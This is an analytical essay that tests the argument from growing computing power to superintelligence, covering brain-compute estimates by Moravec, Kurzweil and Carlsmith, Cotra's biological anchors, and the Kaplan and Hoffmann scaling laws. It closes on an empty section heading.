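# Fallacies in arguments that more computing power will produce a superintelligent being

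## The argument from computing power to superintelligence, step by step

People who argue from computing power to superintelligence claim that computers will keep growing more powerful, that machines will therefore become as intelligent as humans and then far more intelligent, and that the outcome will be a being with great power over the world. The statistician I. J. Good made a well-known related argument in 1965, that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated when computers would have the raw power of a human brain, and set out a case for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) within the first third of the twenty-first century. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, named scaling up computing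 power, models and data as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Speakers often leave part of their reasoning unsaid. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests nearly always voiced their facts and forecasts, but left out about a third of their claims about causes and two fifths of their definitions. The exact shares are soft, since the models had to reconstruct the missing premises and human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. Still, the inference from computing power to superintelligence leans heavily on causes and definitions, so it helps to write all of it down:

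1. Computing power will keep growing.
2. More computing power gives AI systems better measured performance.
3. Better measured performance amounts to general ability.
4. General ability will pass the human level by a wide margin.
5. The result will be a being with great power and aims of its own.

### Computing power and its growth

Researchers call the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system *compute*. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Developers use compute during training to adjust the numbers inside a model until it predicts its data well. Test-time compute is the calculation the finished model performs while it works on a problem, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by generating many answers and keeping the best. A company can therefore get better results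 by training a bigger model or by letting an existing one work for longer.

Genewein and colleagues put three yearly growth rates together. Better hardware has multiplied the calculation that a dollar buys by about 1.5 a year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. The product of these two, 3.75, is close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs. The remaining factor is better algorithms: each year a given result takes about a third of the compute that it took the year before. One way to measure this is to take the score that AlexNet, an image-recognition program, reached in 2012 and work out how little compute a newer method needs to match it. Multiplying all three rates gives the growth of *effective compute*:

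1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The DeepMind researchers round this down to a factor of 10 a year, which would multiply effective compute by ten billion in a decade. They consider the figure conservative and very uncertain. Another estimate they cite puts the algorithmic gain at 6 times a year, which would double the total to 22.5. They estimate that even if spending stopped growing, improvements in hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade.

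Only part of this growth is additional calculation. The algorithmic factor measures how much less calculation is needed to reach a score that earlier models already reached, and the product counts this saving as if it were more chips. "Compute grows tenfold a year" is therefore a statement about effective compute, while the number of arithmetic steps in the largest training runs grows about fourfold. Using the tenfold figure to draw a conclusion about chips or electricity confuses the two quantities.

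### How each claim can hold while the next fails

More compute does not necessarily improve performance. If a computer can just manage to find the shortest tour of twenty cities by checking every possible tour, one a thousand times more powerful could handle twenty-two cities by the same method, but not twenty-three, because each added city multiplies the number of tours. In practice, programmers solve such problems with shortcuts, and Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy examples. Developers may also run short of things other than compute. The report includes an estimate that they will exhaust high-quality training text later this decade, but suggests that data generated by AI systems might fill the gap. Even so, measured performance has improved with compute in recent years, along fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. This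 is good evidence for the step from compute to performance, but an observed regularity does not guarantee that more compute will keep improving performance.

Better performance, in turn, need not be general, because a score measures skill only at what the test contains. Narrow ability is skill at one task or a small family of tasks, while general ability is skill across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and its AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each surpass humans at their own task but cannot do the other's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks; Genewein and colleagues take the median human as their standard. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, because present models already are and lack only breadth. A rising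 score on one test is therefore weak evidence of general ability, and simultaneous gains on many unrelated tasks that nobody trained for are much stronger evidence.

A general system might also level off near the human level. How far beyond that it would have to go to count as superintelligent depends on the definition. Bostrom means an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts wisdom and dealing with other people among the fields, as well as creative work in science. He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things, such as holding a conversation, worse than one person does. Genewein and colleagues set a different and in some ways higher bar. Their superintelligence may be a collective of millions of running copies, but it must outdo large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.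 They imagine, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A machine as good as a human expert in every field would still fall short of both definitions.

The DeepMind researchers think AI is unlikely to stall near the human level, at least for collectives of AI systems. Owners can copy a program perfectly, run it faster and share what one copy learns with the rest. The researchers find it hard to deny that millions or billions of fast copies of a human-level system would together be superintelligent. This is probably the best short defence of the claim that AI would surpass humans by a wide margin. The argument assumes that somebody has already built a human-level system and can pay to run it on that scale. The researchers also leave open how well so many near-identical copies would work together.

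Finally, a superintelligence need not be a being with aims. Bostrom defines superintelligence by intellectual performance. His definition covers a digital computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured brain tissue, and it leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious. A system that answered every question better than any expert, and did nothing between questions, would qualify. Writers often add the assumption of aims through their choice of noun. The AI Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, a reference page on a website for AI safety research, opens by calling superintelligence "a being" and then cites Bostrom, whose word was "intellect". The definition doesn't imply that advanced systems will have goals, though there may be good reasons to expect them to.

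The claim that a superintelligence would have great power is a further step in the argument. An essay published by Edge, a website for writing by scientists and philosophers, argues that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than humans are, and that all sorts of possible technologies could then follow quickly. Skill at inventing does follow from the definition, but speed also depends on other things, because experiments on living bodies or whole economies take time, and building anything takes materials and energy. Genewein and colleagues list limits of this kind and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They add that one can rarely tell from such limits whether it could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing.

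The gaps in the argument compound, so the whole chain can be unlikely even if every step is likely. If a reader gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That figure applies only to this chain of claims, and a superintelligent being might come about even if one of the earlier claims is false.

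### What makes a step fallacious

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and a formal fallacy is an argument that is invalid because of its form. On the standard view, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, an inductive argument is strong if its premises make its conclusion likely.

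Nearly all arguments about the future are inductive, so showing that one falls short of proof is not enough to refute it. *Argument analysis*, a teaching module from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of arguing that a man will not win the Boston marathon tomorrow because he is 99 and in a coma. The argument is invalid, since it is logically possible that he wakes up and wins, but it is still a perfectly good argument. A critic of the argument from computing power therefore has to show either that someone claims certainty on the basis of an invalid step or that the premises give less support than they seem to.

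Four faults account for much of the criticism. One is treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one, which is a formal fallacy: if there is bread, there was flour; there is flour; so there is bread. The same mistake here would be to conclude that computing power will produce superintelligence because superintelligence requires it. Bostrom avoided this by writing that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and discussing where the software might come from. An arguer can always repair the fault by adding the premise that the other requirements will also be met, but that premise needs its own evidence.

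Another mistake is to extend a trend without a reason for it to continue. If a girl is 140 centimetres tall at ten and has been growing six centimetres a year, the trend would make her 3.2 metres tall at forty. This extrapolation breaks no rule of logic, but it is a weak inductive argument. We know why it fails, but we seldom have such knowledge about a new technology. Bostrom avoided this mistake with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every year and a half or two years. He thought the law had little predictive value beyond about fifteen years. Chips might well go on improving after 2012, he said, but the law would be no argument that they would. The six-decade record that Genewein and colleagues report suggests that hardware did go on improving. This does not count against Bostrom's warning, which was about how strongly the trend supported a prediction.

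Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an argument that life has its end in death, that the end of life is happiness, and that death must therefore be happiness. "End" means the finish in the first premise and the purpose in the second. Words such as "intelligence", "performance" and "superhuman" allow the same mistake in debates about AI, because each can refer to one task or to all of them.

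The last of the four is the weak analogy. An example is the argument that a nation that gets new weapons will want to use them, just as a child who gets a new toy will want to play with it. Both have acquired something new, but children play for amusement and risk little, while governments usually go to war after long deliberation and as a last resort.

### Testing an analogy

An argument from analogy says that two things are alike in certain known respects, that the first has some further feature, and that the second therefore probably has it too. The known similarities must be relevant to the inferred one, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with swans and line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments, but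 nobody would conclude that segments of equal length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

Two cases from the history of science illustrate this test. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it not unreasonable that other planets had inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about which properties of a planet matter for life. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound similar in chemical structure to morphine. It made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and later trials showed it to be an effective painkiller. Chemical structure helps determine what a drug does in the body, so the similarity was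 directly relevant to his conclusion.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse made this a requirement, holding that the shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one. Her requirement is somewhat too strict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and inferred, without a theory of the cause, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He then asked for the experiment to be done. When nobody understands the causes, an analogy can still be a reason to consider a hypothesis, but the hypothesis still has to be tested.

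### When an argument fails

Superintelligence could arrive even if every popular argument for it contained a mistake. Genewein and colleagues describe routes that do not depend on scaling alone, including new kinds of algorithms and AI systems that help to improve AI. Critics can commit a formal fallacy too, called denying the antecedent: if computing power were enough by itself, superintelligence would come; computing power is not enough by itself; therefore, superintelligence will not come.

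## Estimates of the brain's computing power

One way to predict when machines will match human intelligence is to estimate how much calculation a brain does and when computers will be able to do as much. Bostrom's 1998 forecast used this method. The reasoning is that the brain produces intelligence by processing signals, so a computer that processes signals at the same rate should be able to do what the brain does. Published estimates of that rate differ by several orders of magnitude. Even an exact figure would not establish whether a computer of that speed would be intelligent.

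### Moravec's estimates

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the disappointing progress of AI on a shortage of computing power. He compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories at the time. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Moravec treated its signal as an image of a million points that the eye renews ten times a second. He took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on such an image, for instance picking out edges. The visual system would then carry out 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 of these operations a second. A PDP-10 needed about 160 seconds for a single one, so it was too slow by a factor of

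10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000

Moravec reduced his estimate by a factor of about ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A separate calculation, based on the number of neurons and how fast they switch, again gave a shortfall of about a millionfold, which he adopted. He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, after which a million dollars would buy the processing power of a human being.

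He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". Engineers with a strong engine can get a clumsy aeroplane into the air and improve it afterwards, and he thought AI researchers could do the same with crude programs and powerful computers. He also claimed that they already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems and lacked only computers powerful enough to run them.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned note filed under the initials JMC, replied within weeks. Its writer was probably John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser. He called the claim about brute-force solutions false, and saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also proposed a test. If speed were the only thing missing, a slow computer should still produce the same results, given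 more time. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 needed 1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to do all the processing that the visual system does on one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate full human vision on one picture. Nobody could do that in 1976, which suggests that researchers lacked the right program as well as the speed.

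Still, a researcher who waits two days for each result cannot try many ideas. Moravec argued that faster machines would let researchers test rival methods against each other, and the reply conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include his millionfold increase in computing power. This weaker claim, that computing power speeds up the search for the right program, is much easier to defend than the claim that it makes the right program unnecessary.

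Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based a new estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because scientists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs do something similar. By his account the retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Therefore:

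retina: 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

brain: 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Moravec predicted that home computers would reach his estimate of the brain's speed before 2030. He checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

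### Kurzweil's and Carlsmith's figures

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue criticizing forecasts like those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, gives his numbers from 2001. Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. By 2049, he expected the same money to buy ten billion times the computing power of a brain. But hardware equal to ten billion brains might only run ten billion minds of ordinary ability. A single intellect far beyond ours would also require a program that could apply all that power to one problem.

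Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a more careful estimate for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts. A companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes the method he trusts most, which counts the signals that neurons send one another. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. He argues that this range probably also covers learning and the brain's other kinds of signalling.

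Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He is sceptical of the retina method. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also adapts to changes in light, for example, and can anticipate where a moving object will be. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The multiplier from retina to brain is also uncertain, ranging from a thousand to a million depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying the top of both ranges gives 10²⁰ FLOP a second for the whole brain, although Carlsmith suspects that these networks use far more calculation than the task needs.

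Carlsmith's report also makes it possible to check the hardware forecasts. In 2020 a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. This approximately matches Moravec's figure for the brain, though he counted instructions rather than FLOP. The chip cost ten times the price he had in mind, but it was available a decade before his deadline, so his hardware forecast looks good. Kurzweil's looks too optimistic, because the V100 provided only 1/2,000 of the computing power per dollar that he expected in 2023.

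### The missing program

Carlsmith also lists Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars and ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. That is 400 times his best guess for the brain and 4,000 times Moravec's, yet nobody had human-level AI in 2020. Moravec had predicted that owners of supercomputers would not waste them on imitating one person, and that AI would have to wait until such power was cheap. This explains why nobody would run a human-level program on such a machine for routine work, but not why nobody had such a program.

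Critics are right that nobody has shown matching the brain's hardware to be sufficient for human-level AI, but they concede too much by saying it may be necessary. Carlsmith gives the analogy of a town that wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one other bridge, also made of brick. By counting the bricks in the old bridge, the builders can learn how many are enough but not how few would do, because a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, estimates of the brain's computing power suggest how much is enough for someone who already has the right program, and a more efficient program might run on less. In his 1976 reply, McCarthy went further and proposed that a well-enough programmed computer of that time could reach human-level intelligence.

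Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software, and Moravec argued that hardware determined the pace of progress and that programs would follow. Moravec cited the recent history of AI as evidence. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, the typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second, and the field made little progress. Once computing power began to double yearly, character recognition, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles all improved. At ten million instructions a second, programmers still had to write the rules for recognising printed letters by hand, but past a hundred million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

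Moravec added the premise that software follows hardware, so he did not commit the formal fallacy of treating a necessary condition as a sufficient one. His examples do support the premise, but they are all single skills, such as reading print or following a road. They show that faster computers helped with tasks that people already knew how to set up as engineering problems. In 1998 nobody knew how to do that for general intelligence.

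### Cotra's biological anchors

In modern AI, training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Training can take far more computation than running the finished software. According to Carlsmith, an image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more. An estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level system therefore accounts for producing the software, which Moravec's calculation left out.

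In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), also written for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the knowledge of 2020. TAI is roughly AI that would raise the growth rate of the world economy from about 3% a year to about 30%. She used facts about biology as starting points, or anchors, for her estimate.

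| Anchor | What it measures | FLOP to train the system |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Calculation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁴, raised to a median of about 10²⁷ |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that calculates about as fast as a brain, with methods like today's | Medians from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Genome | Training a network with brain-like speed but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | About 10³³ |
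| Evolution | Calculation in all animal brains since the first neurons | About 10⁴¹ |

The neural-network anchors carry the most weight in her forecast. Cotra multiplies three quantities: the calculation the model does per second of experience, the length of experience in each training example, and the number of examples. The first is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which she expects about 3 × 10¹⁴. Taking one example per parameter as a rough rule, and one second per example, gives

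10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

which is near the bottom of her range. Some skills may need much longer examples. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing, describes the length in question as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while a model that runs a company might have to wait years. If each example lasts three years, or about 10⁸ seconds, the total rises to 3 × 10³⁸. Cotra called this length her biggest source of uncertainty, and it accounts for most of the gap between 10³¹ and 10³⁸.

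The same rule gives the genome figure in the table. The genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, and Cotra's examples for this anchor last five years (1.6 × 10⁸ seconds) on average, so the product is 10¹⁶ × 1.6 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁸, or about 10³³. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network, because nobody understands how a genome encodes a brain.

According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A later post on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that she had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Correcting this moves her dates earlier, but it concerns the supply of computing power and does not show whether any of the anchors measures the amount required.

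### Yudkowsky's objection and the defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks the whole method is unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he says that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He compares these forecasters to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

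He supports this by arguing that if comparing the resources brains and machines consume were a good way to forecast AGI, it should work for energy as well as for computation. Yet the brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that the energy comparison is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

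The reductio proves less than Yudkowsky wants it to. By the test for analogies described earlier, a shared feature must be relevant to the conclusion, and calculation is more relevant to intelligence than wattage is. Comparing calculation rates accounts for the enormous difference in how much a 20-watt pocket calculator and a 20-watt brain calculate, but not for how well each uses its calculations. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on this last point, since a chip can perform billions of sequential steps per second, while a neuron manages a few hundred at best. A good programmer might exploit this speed to build a mind that does less total calculation than the brain.

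Defenders of the method reply that the brain proves general intelligence is possible. Evolution produced it without foresight or understanding, so the computation evolution used should be an upper limit on what intelligent engineers would need for their own search. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec give a version of this reply, saying that evolution is stupid and that people with the same computing power should soon work out what to do with it. Yudkowsky answers that, by that reasoning, supercomputers of the time should have matched a spider's vision and agility, but they did not.

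That answer works against Moravec's estimate, which covers only the computing power needed to run a finished brain. It works less well against the evolution anchor, which covers the computation needed to search for one. But the evolution anchor is not a strict upper limit either, because Cotra counts the computation in animals' brains and leaves out their environment, such as weather, prey and rivals, which engineers would have to simulate or replace. We can also infer little from evolution's one known success about how often such a search would fail. The anchor gives some reason to think that an enormous search could succeed, but hardly any information about when a search using less computation will.

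Yudkowsky rejected these forecasts, but he expected AI sooner than Cotra did, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay. The essay adds that he once took even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

### A lifetime of calculation and GPT-4

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at Carlsmith's best guess a brain does

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

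between birth and the age of thirty. In 2019 the largest training run, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP by Cotra's estimate. OpenAI did not disclose how much it used for GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, but outside estimates put the figure at about 2 × 10²⁵. That is some twenty times a human's first thirty years. GPT-4 could write about almost any subject, but it could not have taken over an ordinary office job from start to finish.

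If these estimates are right, GPT-4 is a counterexample to the claim that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough for human-level generality, whatever the training method. This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over thirty years. Training GPT-4 took 2,000 times the lower figure but only a fifth of the higher one, so someone who favours the top of the range can say that no one had yet tested the claim.

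The example is also consistent with Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor. She never expected machines to learn as efficiently as children, because evolution builds a good deal into newborns and language models need far more experience than a person does. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, on text that would take about a hundred lifetimes to read. Cotra also cited a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the artificial version typically cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times more to manufacture. She therefore set her median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, though she admitted that the exact factor was somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4's training used a fiftieth of that. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4's release, they would have reached 10²⁷ around 2026.

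GPT-4 also does not show that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little in principle. If Carlsmith's figure is right, children learn with about that much, so a computer with an equally good learning method presumably could too. GPT-4 may have needed a better method, more computation or both, and the comparison does not show which.

### Thorstad's transistor count

The philosopher David Thorstad has a simpler argument against inferring intelligence from hardware. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, as expected from 25 doublings, one every two years (2²⁵ ≈ 33.6 million), but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

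Thorstad's point is a good objection to anyone who assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, and Kurzweil's figure of ten billion brains for $1,000 can easily leave that impression. But "33 million times more intelligent" has no clear meaning, since no scale of intelligence allows such a multiplication. A defender can also accept Thorstad's point and still hold that computing power and intelligence are linked.

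Moravec's own account of robot vision did not assume that ability grows in proportion to computing power. In 1998 he wrote that a million instructions a second were enough to follow a white line, ten million to follow complex grey patches, a hundred million to follow a road, and a thousand million to form a coarse picture of the surrounding space. Each further step added one modest skill and required ten times as much computing power as the one before. On that scale a 33-millionfold increase is about seven and a half steps, which seems much closer to what happened.

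## Scaling laws and what they predict

Moravec's list of robot skills, each needing ten times the computing power of the last, was a rough impression. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured a similar relationship for language models and fitted formulas to it. These formulas, called scaling laws, relate a model's errors to its size, training data and compute. They helped persuade AI companies to spend far more on training, and people who expect superintelligence from more compute often cite them. But they only predict how well a model will guess the next word of a text, so people who cite them must also show that better guessing leads to intelligence.

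### Kaplan's formulas

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss at that point is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers average this loss over text the model did not see in training. An average loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%.

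Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The number of layers and other details of a model's shape made little difference. Size, data and compute made a large and regular one:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

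L(D) = (Dc / D)^0.095

L(C) = (Cc / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position), D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the least compute needed to reach the loss. The first formula assumes ample data, the second assumes a large enough model, and the third assumes the best split of compute between model size and data. The fitted constants Nc, Dc and Cc are 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Each is the value at which its formula would give a loss of 1, and all three depend on how the text is split into tokens.

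The small exponent in the third formula means that compute reduces the loss slowly. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes

2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

times the compute. The formula held over eight orders of magnitude, which is an impressive record for such a simple rule. But Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain it, and warned that without one it is hard to know when to trust it. They also noticed that their formulas contradict each other if extended far enough, because the one for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the one for data allows. They put the clash at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and inferred that the laws must break down by then.

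### Hoffmann's formula and the floor

The clash arose because Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on bigger models and little of it on more data. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced this advice partly to a flaw in the earlier experiments, which had used the same schedule of training adjustments for long and short runs. They trained more than 400 models themselves and found that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the compute. Their formula is

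L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and tokens, though N now counts all the parameters. A = 406.4 and B = 410.7 are fitted constants. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. E = 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer could nearly always have continued in some other way.

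Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If a developer splits the compute, C, optimally between N and D, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^−0.15, since 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the distance between the loss and its floor, and about 90 times the compute halves that distance. These figures are rough because the constants come from one of three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, and for large models it gives a far higher optimal amount of data than the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of their data to re-examine the fit.

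The formula fits much of what happened before 2022, but the advice changed after only two years, which is a reason for caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord finds it paradoxical that the laws behind the AI boom show accuracy improving so slowly with compute. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's formula says that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. Halving the loss once takes about a million times more compute, which the largest training runs would reach in ten years at the fourfold yearly growth described earlier. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, this would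 take about six years. Ord points out that the algorithmic improvements counted in effective compute reduce the compute required by a constant factor but don't change the exponent.

He accepts that AI has improved quickly. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each new model used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. He thinks the scaling laws impressed AI developers because there was so much room to increase spending, and because developers thought the result might be worth an enormous price.

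Ord is right that the returns diminish, but how poor they look depends on the measure. When the loss halves from 3 to 1.5, the probability a model typically gives the right token more than quadruples. Kaplan and colleagues suggested imagining that random tokens are added to every passage. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount without making any model worse, so the distance from the lowest possible loss is more meaningful than the loss itself. Using 70 times the compute cuts the loss by about 19% according to Kaplan's formula, and cuts that distance nearly in half according to Hoffmann's.

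Hoffmann's formula also supports Ord, because its floor of 1.69 means that no amount of compute would bring the loss from 3 down to 1.5. On either formula, each further halving of the loss above any floor requires the same large multiple of compute. Anyone who uses these laws to predict steady progress therefore has to assume that effective compute will keep multiplying, which is a much stronger assumption than that it will keep growing.

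### From lower loss to greater ability

None of these formulas includes a measure of intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues left to later research the question of whether a lower loss would make models better at useful language tasks. This step is disputed, and people who accept it usually do so because of what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call the compression hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model that has to predict text it has never seen cannot rely on memory. It needs compact patterns that generate the text, and the most useful of these may amount to a model of the world that the text describes.

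A model can gain a valuable skill while its average loss barely falls. For example, the surest way to predict what follows "417 × 38 =" is to multiply. Suppose that only one token in a million belongs to the answer to a multiplication, and that learning to multiply cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by 0.000005, which nobody would notice on a graph. The example also helps sceptics, because a model could get within 0.000005 of the same loss without learning to multiply.

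Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the size and more than four times as much text. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, the average score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it rose from 29.5% to 43.6% when the models saw no examples first. Yet both models scored 81.8% on a test of physical common sense, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. So a small improvement in loss can accompany large gains in skill, but the loss cannot be used to predict which skills will improve.

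### The lookup table and the ladder

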